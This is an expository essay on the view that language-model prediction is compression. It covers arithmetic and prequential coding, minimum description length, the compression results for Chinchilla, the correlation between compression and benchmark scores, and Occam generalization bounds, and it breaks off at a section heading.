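# Prediction as compression in language models: what it implies about generalization and agency

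## What language models are trained to do and how description length is measured

A language model is a computer program, in practice a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each way it might continue. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, shows that a good predictor of a text can be used to encode that text in fewer bits, so a model that has learned to predict text is also a text compressor. The compression view is the claim that such a model is best understood as a compressor.

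People draw two opposing inferences from the idea that prediction is compression. The first is that a model that compresses well also generalizes, meaning that it will do well on material it never met in training. *Physics in Next-token Prediction* (2024) puts this bluntly, claiming that higher compression makes a model more intelligent. The second is that a model that only compresses has no goals, so there is no more reason to fear its plans than a zip file's. This is a deflationary description, one that calls a model "only" something simple and concludes that it lacks some further capacity. Both inferences depend on a length in bits, which in turn depends on what one agrees to count.

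### Prediction, loss and the later stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Common words are usually a single token, and rare words are usually split into several. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 across the other tokens.

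Language models are trained on existing text, so the correct next token is always known. The training program takes the probability the network gave to that token and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it that training can change) to make that probability slightly higher. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token given probability 1/2 has a penalty of 1 bit, one given 0.9 has about 0.15 bits, and one given 1/1000 has about 10 bits. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on text, reduces it.

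A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues documents. If given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because some documents, such as exam papers, are lists of questions. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which covers all later training. Carpenter (2023), in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*, wrote that in the step from GPT-4 to ChatGPT, people rank possible outputs and developers retrain the network on the result. Another part of post-training is reinforcement learning on rewards. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder explained that the model works through a problem in perhaps thousands of steps, a grader scores the solution, and the score serves as the training signal for every step. The developer is now training the model to raise that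 score rather than the probability of existing text.

The second inference is about goal-directed behaviour, or agency, which means choosing actions for their expected consequences in order to bring about preferred outcomes. A chess program has agency in this sense if it works out where its moves lead and chooses the ones that lead to better positions. A table of past rainfall can be useful for forecasting, but it has no agency because it doesn't choose actions. The definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

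### Code length, and who pays for the model

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that if a sender and receiver hold the same model, a text to which the model gives probability p can be sent in −log₂ p bits. This is the text's code length. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) notes that rounding adds at most one bit for the whole message, and arithmetic coding comes close to this in practice. Conversely, if a code gives each text x a string of ℓ(x) bits, and no string is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^−ℓ(x) over all texts cannot exceed 1. A code can therefore give short strings to only a few texts, and choosing which texts get them amounts to assigning probabilities.

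The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The code length is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which is why *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) treats this loss as a compression objective. Without prediction, each token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 16,000 bits. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token reduces this to 3,000 bits.

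The receiver also needs the model to decode the message. A network that had memorised a novel perfectly would encode it in zero bits, but only because the network already contained the novel. The total description length must therefore include the bits needed to describe the network.

Kolmogorov complexity is the most general way to charge. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A million zeros have a tiny K. For a million fair coin flips there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results. The measure depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for the digits of π makes those digits look very simple indeed. The dependence has a limit. For any two general-purpose languages A and B,

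K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A, and is the same for every x. Against a terabyte of text c is negligible. When two explanations of a small data set differ by a few dozen bits, c can decide which of them counts as simpler. A harder limit is that no program can compute K in general. One can exhibit a short program for x, but to rule out every shorter one would require knowing which of the shorter candidates will ever finish running, and no general method settles that.

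The minimum description length principle (MDL) is the workable substitute. It swaps the set of all programs for a chosen family of models, and prefers the model M that makes

L(M) + L(D|M)

as small as possible, where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|M) the code length of the data D once the model is known. Statisticians call this a two-part code, because the sender first transmits the model and then the data. In the reading of *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), regularities that one can reuse go into the first part, and whatever is peculiar to the sample stays in the second. A curve through every point of a scatter plot leaves nothing over for the second part but needs as many coefficients as there are points. A straight line needs two, and leaves the errors to be written out.

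In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give Johannes Kepler as an example of compression, since he reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. They point out that a stenographer could also compress Brahe's catalogue by copying it in shorthand, with no gain for astronomy. They therefore deny that compression and understanding are the same thing, though they think understanding reliably brings compression with it.

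Neural networks are very poor compressors under the simplest two-part code, even when they classify well. Blier and Ollivier asked how many bits it takes to send the class labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, to someone who already has the pictures. Without a model, it takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, roughly 200 times as many, before any labels are encoded.

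### The prequential code

A prequential code shortens the description by never transmitting the model. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a learning procedure. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained model, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that item, which gives them the same slightly better model to use for the second item. They repeat this for the rest of the data.

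Take a coin that lands heads 15 times in a row. A learner that never updates gives heads a probability of 1/2 every time and spends 15 bits. Another learner follows an old rule of Laplace's: after k heads and no tails, it gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(k+2). The first flip has probability 1/2 and costs 1 bit. The second has 2/3 and costs 0.58 bits, the third has 3/4 and costs 0.42, and by the fifteenth the probability is 15/16 and the cost is down to 0.09. The probability of the whole run is

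1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 15/16 = 1/16,

since each denominator cancels against the next numerator. So the total is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Nobody told the receiver that the coin favours heads. The receiver got there from the flips already decoded.

But learning lengthens the code when there is no pattern to find. After h heads in n flips, the full rule gives the next flip a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) of being heads. If the coin had come up heads eight times and tails seven, in any order, this learner would have needed about 16.7 bits, more than the 15 needed by a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2.

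After 15 heads, the learner assigns heads a probability of 16/17. A sender who used that probability from the start would have needed only about 1.3 bits. The other 2.7 bits are the regret, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the prequential code length minus the code length of the same data under the finished model. The regret corresponds to L(M) in a two-part code. Yang and colleagues point out that this correspondence was for some time an unproven intuition, because every bit in the message encodes data and none is set aside for weights. Their paper proves that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights.

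Changing the code makes an enormous difference to the figures. Blier and Ollivier got a prequential length of 45,300 bits for the CIFAR-10 labels, against 166,000 with no model, using a network that also classified 93.3% of new pictures correctly. The labels for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, took 199,000 bits with no model and 4,100 with the prequential code. Deep networks therefore do compress their data, provided the receiver does the training. This condition is legitimate because a model counts as good in the MDL sense if at least one good encoding of it exists, even if other encodings are inefficient.

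The same trick works for language models, and *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) sets it out as a theorem. Let a model train once through a corpus, in batches of B tokens, with average loss L_t on batch t at the moment the batch arrives. Then there is a lossless compressed version of the corpus with length

B × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T) + the length of the training code,

where T is the number of batches. The receiver runs the same training code from the same starting weights, decodes a batch, makes the same update as the sender and goes on to the next. The number of weights appears nowhere in the formula, so a model with a hundred billion of them costs no more to send than a small one, apart from a line or two of code. What counts is the area under the whole loss curve and not its last point. Of two models that end at the same loss, the one that learned faster is the better compressor.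 The single pass matters as well: once a network has trained on a page, its loss on that page is no longer a fair price for sending it.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) relates prequential code length to Kolmogorov complexity. The code length plus the complexity of the learning procedure is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. In general, nobody can say how far below that bound the true value lies.

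### Where the compression view came from

In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess a hidden English text letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. He noted that the list of guess counts encoded the text, since an identical twin of the guesser could use it to recover the original. From the counts he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader can see the previous 100 letters, compared with 4.75 bits if each letter or space were drawn with equal probability.

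In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains that this predictor corresponds to a best possible compressor, whose code length is the Kolmogorov complexity, and that neither the predictor nor the compressor is computable. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978.

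According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence, launched a prize of 50,000 euros in 2006 for compressing an extract of Wikipedia, because he considers the ability to compress well closely related to intelligence. The fund has since grown to 500,000 euros and the file to a gigabyte. The hosts of CoRecursive, a programming podcast, explain that a winner receives 500,000 × (1 − S/L) euros, where S is the new size and L the old record, so a 1% reduction earns 5,000 euros. The record they quoted was 110,793,128 bytes, just under 0.9 bits per character. Hutter's rules count the decompression program towards the size and limit computing time and memory, which excludes large language models.

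Two talks in 2023 brought the view to a wide audience in machine learning. Jack Rae, then a team lead at OpenAI, gave "Compression for AGI" on 27 February. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, circulated the abstract, which is fairly carefully worded. Rae's hypothesis is that statistical models that compress their source data better thereby learn "more fundamental and general capabilities" from it, and that large models are "beginning to validate" this. He states as fact that the larger language models are state-of-the-art lossless compressors, based on the sum of training losses given above. The abstract also mentions some "persistent limitations" on the way to optimal compression. Retellings tend to be stronger. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes Rae as arguing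 that compression is a synonym for intelligence. The models' compression has been measured, but the claim that it produces general capabilities is a hypothesis, and it doesn't specify how much capability to expect from a given saving in bits.

In a talk that August at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, "An Observation on Generalization", Sutskever asked why learning from raw text or images should help with any other task (transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*). Learning from labelled examples comes with a guarantee that if training error is low and there is more training data than the model has adjustable parameters, error on new cases from the same distribution will also be low. There seemed to be no similar guarantee for learning from raw data.

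His answer was to imagine compressing two data sets together, where X is the raw data and Y is the task one cares about. A good enough compressor should need no more bits to compress them together than separately, and any bits it saves come from structure that X and Y share. He then made the claim precise for the Kolmogorov compressor. Its output is longer than any other compressor's by at most the length of that compressor's program, so anyone who uses it has exploited almost everything useful in X.

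The argument so far is mathematical and concerns a compressor that nobody can build. Sutskever extended it to real networks by analogy. He said that training a large network is a kind of search over small programs, and that bigger networks come closer to the ideal, "if you squint hard enough". He conceded that one can explain the behaviour of GPT models without the theory, as learning the distribution of text on the internet, and that "lots of waving of hands" was still necessary. As a more direct test, he offered a 2020 OpenAI model that predicted images pixel by pixel. The better it predicted pixels, the better its internal features worked for classifying the images, though on ImageNet it did not quite match the best unsupervised methods of the day.

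The argument in the talk does not guarantee good results on data from a different source, nor does it rule out models having goals. In the later interview with Patel, Sutskever said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. That opinion is consistent with the talk, because the theorem compares a compressor with other compressors on the same files, not with a person who learns to drive in a few dozen hours.

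## Why good prediction and good compression are the same task, and where the equivalence stops

A text's code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco worked out in the 1970s, is the usual way to encode the text in about that many bits. It turns any model that predicts the next token into a compressor.

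### Arithmetic coding

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides this interval among the possible first tokens, in a fixed order, and gives each token a share proportional to its probability. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that share in the same way among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The less likely a token is, the more it narrows the interval.

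Suppose a message has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first token's share might be the lower half, from 0 to 1/2. The second token gets a quarter of that, say from 1/4 to 3/8. The third gets an eighth of the second token's share, say from 18/64 to 19/64. No other three-token message ends in this interval, so any number inside it identifies the message. In binary, the numbers from 18/64 up to 19/64 are exactly those that begin 0.010010. The encoder therefore sends 010010, whose length of 6 bits is the sum of 1, 2 and 3 bits for the three tokens.

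The receiver has the same model and retraces these steps. The number 0.010010 lies in the lower half, which identifies the first token. The receiver then computes the model's probabilities for the second token, divides the lower half accordingly, and checks where the number falls. The sender and receiver must compute exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny discrepancy could put the number in a neighbouring token's share and garble everything after it.

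The final interval in this example happens to line up with the binary digits, but not every interval does. The interval from 3/8 to 5/8 is 1/4 wide and should take 2 bits. But the numbers that begin 0.01 run from 1/4 to 1/2, and those that begin 0.10 run from 1/2 to 3/4, so neither range fits inside it. Three digits are enough, since every number that begins 0.011 lies between 3/8 and 1/2. This kind of mismatch adds at most 2 bits per message, however long the message is. Arithmetic coding can use far fewer bits than simpler codes. A token with probability 0.9 has a code length of 0.15 bits, but a code that gave every token its own string of bits would use at least 1 bit for it. For a thousand such tokens, arithmetic coding needs at most about 154 bits instead of 1,000.

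Worse predictions make the compressed message longer. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, no code can average fewer than 0.47 bits per flip over a long run, a minimum called the coin's entropy. A model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 uses 1 bit per flip, which is 0.53 bits more than the minimum. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, and it is also the amount by which the model's cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Reducing the loss by a tenth of a bit per token therefore shortens the compressed file by a tenth of a bit per token, and in this sense prediction and compression are the same task.

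### Large language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues attached an arithmetic coder to Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They used it to compress a gigabyte each of text, images and speech in separate 2,048-byte pieces. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, but it reduced patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and LibriSpeech audiobook recordings to 16.4%. PNG, a standard lossless image format, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a similar format for sound, reduced the recordings to 30.3%. The Chinchilla figures come from the paper's abstract. Its results table gives 48.0% and 21.0%, which are still smaller than the PNG and FLAC figures.

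The model could do this because it picked up the patterns in each piece as it processed it, with no change to its weights. A network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, lacked this versatility. It compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images. On random bytes, which no compressor can reliably shorten, Chinchilla's output was slightly longer than its input.

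These percentages exclude the model's size. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the receiver needs all of it to decode one gigabyte of data. Including the model brings the compressed size to about 14,000% of the original. The program for gzip, a common file compressor, is a few kilobytes long, so including it doesn't visibly change gzip's result.

The size of the model matters less as the amount of data grows. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, against 23.0% for LZMA2, a strong standard compressor. That saves an extra 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of text, so the savings would offset Chinchilla's own 140 gigabytes after about 950 gigabytes of text. Smaller networks do better on smaller data sets, and Delétang and colleagues found that the best model size depended on the size of the data set. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*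 (2024) looked for the best balance between model size and compression, using networks of only a few million weights trained on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio. With the weights included, the best network compressed audio it had not been trained on to 49% of its size, against 54% for FLAC. But the small networks generally did poorly on kinds of data that were missing from their training.

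Prequential coding avoids sending the weights, but it compresses short files poorly because an untrained network predicts badly at first. *Nacrith* (2026) gives figures for NNCP, a compressor that trains a network on the file while compressing it. NNCP needs about 1.19 bits per byte for 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, but about 3.96 for a 152-kilobyte copy of *Alice in Wonderland*, which is worse than gzip.

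### From a compressor back to a predictor

Delétang and colleagues also used a compressor, gzip, to predict. They appended each possible next symbol to the text and measured how much longer the compressed file became. A symbol that adds k bits gets a weight of 2^−k. They gave gzip the left half of each row of pixels in a photograph and had it generate the right half. Neither gzip nor Chinchilla produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier.

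gzip looks for little beyond repeated strings and common symbols, which may be explanation enough. But the method also has a flaw of its own. Files grow by whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between two weights is always a power of two. Suppose the true probabilities of two symbols are 0.6 and 0.4. The closest ratio available is 2 to 1, which wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol. That is 14 bits over a thousand symbols, and the total keeps growing with the length of the text.

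*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) proves that a better conversion is possible when the compressor preserves order. If one text comes before another in dictionary order, its compressed version must also come first. Arithmetic coding meets this condition because it lays out the tokens' shares in a fixed order.

The theorem has two halves. Let δ be the number of bits by which a predictor's average loss on a complete text exceeds the lowest possible loss. Then:

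- from an efficient predictor with excess δ, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor with excess at most δ + 2
- from an efficient order-preserving compressor with excess δ, one can build an efficient predictor with excess at most δ.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The first half uses arithmetic coding, which has an overhead of 2 bits. The second half comes from feeding random bits to the decompressor. If a text compresses to ℓ bits, a random string begins with those bits with probability 2^−ℓ, and the decompressor then outputs that text. The decompressor therefore outputs the text with probability at least 2^−ℓ, so the text's code length under these probabilities is at most ℓ.

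A predictor also has to compute the probability of each next token. The probability that a text begins with "The cat" is the fraction of all random strings that decompress to such texts, but there are far too many strings to try. All texts that begin with "The cat" sit together in dictionary order, so when decompression preserves that order, the strings that decompress to them form one unbroken block. A binary search, which halves the range at every step, can then find each end of the block. With strings of 1,000 bits, this takes about 1,000 steps per end instead of 2^1000 trials. The block's share of all strings is the probability of "The cat", and dividing it by the probability of "The" gives the probability of "cat" as the next word.

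Without the condition on order, the strings may be scattered, and Mazor and colleagues show that there may be no efficient method. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. Nobody has proved that they exist, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but most cryptographers believe that they do.

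The counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Each item of data consists of the 2n output bits followed by the n-bit seed. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator again to recover the output. This takes n bits, and no compressor can do better on average. A predictor, however, has to predict the output before it sees the seed. An efficient predictor can do little better on the output than it could on coin flips, so encoding the output with its predictions takes about 2n bits. If it did substantially better, one could use its probabilities to distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of the generator. For long seeds, every efficient predictor therefore needs at least nearly n more bits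 per item than the compressor, which is both efficient and optimal.

The problem arises because the seed comes after the generator's output. If the seed came first, a predictor could use n bits to encode it, then run the generator and predict the rest with certainty. A document that gave a file's checksum (a short fingerprint computed from the file) before the file itself would pose the same problem on a small scale. Ordinary prose contains little text like this, so the result is no reason to expect language models to predict prose badly.

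This result limits what one can infer from the word "compression". Every good predictor gives a good compressor, but the converse holds only if the compressor preserves order or one-way functions do not exist. Mazor and colleagues show that if one-way functions do not exist, any efficient compressor yields a predictor that is nearly as good. The result also bears on the argument in Sutskever's 2023 talk, which compared neural networks to the Kolmogorov compressor. That ideal compressor would need little more than n bits for the seed data, but no network that reads from left to right in a reasonable time could come close, however large. Larger networks may approach the ideal on ordinary text, but that is an empirical question.

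### Compression and benchmark scores

The theorem does not cover whether a good predictor can do anything else, such as solve equations or write programs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 public language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen to be too recent for the models to have trained on. Models that needed fewer bits tended to have higher average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A model's compression predicted its average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

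The correlation depended on the kind of text, and was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these appeared to have trained on benchmark questions, and the Qwen models did score higher than their compression predicted. All 31 models were base models, since post-training changes a model's probabilities so that it no longer compresses arbitrary text well. The result therefore doesn't directly cover the assistants that most people use.

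Huang and colleagues call the linear relationship between compression and benchmark scores "a universal principle", which goes further than their evidence. Models with more weights and more training text usually predict better and score higher on benchmarks. A strong correlation would appear whether predicting text produced the abilities or the two merely tended to improve together.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, later repeated the coding part of the test with newer models and found a logarithmic relationship rather than a linear one. At first they saw no clear correlation, partly because some base models answered in the wrong format. On one Python benchmark, the grading program could extract nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers, but after brief training on format this happened only once. They gave all their models this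 training and tested them in several programming languages on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was then −0.956. In a logarithmic relationship, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so the same saving adds more points to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. The fit was worse for single tasks, and they concede that it is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its compression.

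Together, the two studies suggest that compression can rank base models with little compute, provided that the test text is new and resembles the tasks of interest. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) ranks models by the percentage of a document's original size that its ideal encoding would occupy. It counts bytes of the original document because models split text into tokens differently, which makes bits per token hard to compare. But the format problem also shows that a score can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with prediction, since StarCoder2-3B did not need to learn much about programming to stop giving blank answers.

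### Whether compressing is understanding

Sutskever argues for a link between prediction and understanding with the example of a detective story, which Queloz and Beckmann retell. Near the end of the story, the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name reliably, a reader must have followed the lies, the facts and the motives. A predictor that was good enough at predicting the next word would therefore have to understand the plot.

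The argument that a model must follow a mystery's plot to predict the culprit's name is persuasive for a perfect predictor but of limited use for judging a real one. If ten suspects are equally likely, the culprit's name takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to encode. A novel of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits each takes 300,000 bits. A model that solved the mystery would save about a thousandth of one percent of that, and it could save far more by getting slightly better at predicting commas, so the average loss is very poor evidence of whether a model has followed the plot. Testing that would require measuring the loss on the culprit's name across many unfamiliar mysteries.

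Queloz and Beckmann reach a similar conclusion. They argue that compression always reflects a grasp of some structure, though not necessarily that of the subject matter. They compare two people who shortened Brahe's catalogue, Kepler and a stenographer. To invent a useful shorthand, the stenographer must have noticed which terms recur in the catalogue, and so grasped the structure of the notation. Kepler grasped the structure of the planets' motion, so he could work out where Venus would be on a later night, which no shorthand makes possible. Similarly, a zip compressor exploits real patterns in how strings recur but none in the subject matter. In their view, understanding a domain means having an internal model of how its parts are related, one that makes prediction and compression possible.

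A case from logic shows that the shortest set of rules isn't always the most useful. One can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" in terms of a single connective, "not both", written ↑. This makes the dictionary of basic connectives as small as it can be, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements quickly become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the total description length accounts for this, because it includes the statements as well as the dictionary. In everyday reasoning, using the single connective lengthens the statements by more than it shortens the dictionary. Still, the discovery that one connective suffices is an advance in understanding for someone who studies logic itself.

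*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. In those experiments, people had judged, for example, how typical a robin or a bat is as a bird. The study examined how more than 40 models represent the same words internally, as lists of numbers. When words with similar representations were grouped together, the groups matched the human categories well above chance. But the representations captured little of what people consider typical, and for most models the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT-large, a network with 340 million weights trained to fill in missing words, matched the human categories at least as well as next-token predictors a hundred times its size.

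Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress so aggressively that they lose meaning, and that compression doesn't predict ability. They found no correlation between their compression score and results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their score measures how compactly one can describe words by sorting them into groups, which discards the differences between the words in a group. Huang and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to reproduce a text exactly. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the two teams' findings don't contradict each other.

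Part of the models' advantage over people on the sorting score may come from the method. The score rewards groups whose members have similar representations. The algorithm that formed the models' groups searches for such groups, while people formed their categories for other purposes. The weak match with human typicality is more informative because it does not depend on the score. It shows that a network can predict text well while its representations of words differ from human concepts, at least by this test.

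### The same code length from different mechanisms

Even an exact code length may be a poor measure of the network being evaluated. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, a language model encoded the moves of chess games. A move written as plain text took 9.828 bits on average. Adding a program that supplies the legal moves reduced the average to 6.545 bits. The saving came from the chess rules in that program and required no learning by the language model.

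Two programs could predict a grandmaster's moves in different ways. One looks up each position in a huge table of past games and reports how often players chose each move. The other searches through possible continuations and gives higher probabilities to moves that lead to better positions. If both programs give the same probabilities in every position of a tournament, their code lengths for that tournament are identical, even though only one of them searches for good moves.

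A short code length rules out some mechanisms, since gzip could not match Chinchilla on Wikipedia however long it ran. But code length cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same probabilities, because it is calculated only from the text and those probabilities. Finding out whether a model plans requires examining its internal workings or observing what it does in other situations.

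## What a short description guarantees on data from the same source

If a rule fits a large sample and takes few bits to write down, it will almost certainly do well on new cases from the same source. This holds whatever the rule's internal mechanism, which the code length doesn't reveal. Learning theorists call this result an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. It is the most solid part of the claim that compression brings generalization.

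### The Occam bound

Suppose that a source produces emails, each of which is either spam or not, and that someone draws n of them independently. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels another email from that source. Before anyone sees the sample, fix a binary code that gives every possible rule its own string of bits, with no string the beginning of another. Write |f| for the length of rule f's string. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f that labels all n emails correctly has

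error(f) ≤ (|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Here δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading sample. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof, which starts with a single rule chosen in advance. If the rule's error rate is p, it labels all n emails correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). A rule that is wrong 1% of the time labels 1,000 emails without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts.

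A learner, however, picks its rule after seeing the sample. Among ten million rules that are each wrong 1% of the time, about 430 would on average fit the whole sample by luck, and the learner might pick one of them. To account for this, the proof gives each rule f an allowance of δ × 2^(−|f|). If a rule's error is above the limit in the formula, its probability of fitting the whole sample is below its allowance, because the limit is the value of p at which e^(−pn) equals the allowance. The allowances add up to at most δ because, as noted earlier, the sum of 2^(−|f|) over all rules cannot exceed 1 for such a code (the Kraft inequality). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that at least one rule with an error above its limit fits the sample is at most δ.

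For a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 samples, with δ = 0.01, the limit is (693.1 + 4.6)/100,000, or about 0.70%. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the limit only to 0.71%, so nearly all of it comes from the rule's length. Without a rule, 100,000 yes-or-no labels take 100,000 bits, so this rule compresses them to 1% of that length. A rule that listed the labels would need about 100,000 bits, and its limit would be 69%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

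The guarantee requires that the samples be independent and that new cases come from the same source. The code must also be fixed in advance, since otherwise one could invent a code that describes the chosen rule in one bit. The guarantee holds regardless of how the learner found the rule or whether a shorter rule exists. A rule with no known short description may still generalize well.

Allowing a much wider choice of rules weakens the guarantee only slightly. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that making a finite set of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to each rule's length. In the example above, that raises the bound by 0.014 percentage points. This helps to explain why general-purpose networks can compete with specialised ones on familiar data. But the bound does not apply to inputs from other sources, where two equally short rules that fit the same sample can disagree.

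Most trained models make some mistakes even on their training data. For them, a similar argument gives

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √((|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 for an error rate. The 1,000-bit rule's error on new cases could now exceed its training error by up to 5.9 percentage points, and halving this gap would take four times as much data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research and check their models on a validation set. If all that an agent takes from that set fits into k bits, it could have ended up with at most 2^k different models, and the union bound covers them all.

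### From counting weights to compressing them

The Occam bound limits the error to 44,400% for a network with a million 32-bit weights trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an error limit above 100% as an example.

The number of weights is a poor measure because it is the same whatever the network has learned. As Blier and Ollivier note, common image networks can reach 100% accuracy on training pictures with random labels. Such a network has learned nothing that helps with new pictures, yet it has as many weights as one trained on the true labels. A useful bound has to depend on what the trained network contains.

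Blier and Ollivier made this comparison on handwritten digits, using a variational code, which stores each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. With true labels, the total was well below the length without a model, and about half of it was information in the weights. When the labels were random, the weights contained no information and the total was the same as the length without a model. Another code could not have done much better on the random labels, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sets of labels. The probability that any program shortens a set of random labels by more than 21 bits is less than one in a million.

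Several methods can shorten the description of a network trained on true labels. For CIFAR-10, pruning and rounding the weights still left more than 14 million bits. Another method trains the network along a few hundred or a few thousand random directions instead of adjusting every weight separately. The receiver can regenerate the directions from a shared random seed, so the description doesn't have to include them. With 2,900 directions, the CIFAR-10 description took 92,800 bits, but accuracy on new pictures was only 70%. For handwritten digits, 290 directions were enough for 90% accuracy, in 9,280 bits.

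With such savings, the formula for imperfect rules implies that if the digit network's training error was also about 10%, its error on new digits is almost certainly below 33%, whereas guessing gets 90% wrong. The same calculation for the CIFAR-10 network gives a limit of 110%, which guarantees nothing because error can't exceed 100%. Compression can make the guarantee useful, but only if it shrinks the network enough relative to the amount of data and keeps it accurate.

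The prequential code did far better than these methods on CIFAR-10. The Occam bound doesn't directly apply to it, because the receiver needs the training pictures to repeat the training, so the code depends on the sample. Yang, Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on regret, the extra bits that the prequential code uses while the network is still learning. They proved a bound for a fixed, finite test set, but it multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence. An expected regret of 10,000 bits would become 400,000, eight times the number of training pictures, and the bound would be vacuous.

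Their experiments are more encouraging. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.08. The relationship was similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, apart from three networks that had barely learned their training data. The researchers have not yet tested regret on language models.

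The correlation is less surprising given that the prequential code length is itself a running total of losses on data the network has not yet trained on. Blier and Ollivier attribute the code's efficiency to the network's ability to generalize at each stage. In this case, good generalization explains the compression at least as much as the compression explains good generalization.

### The first bounds for language models

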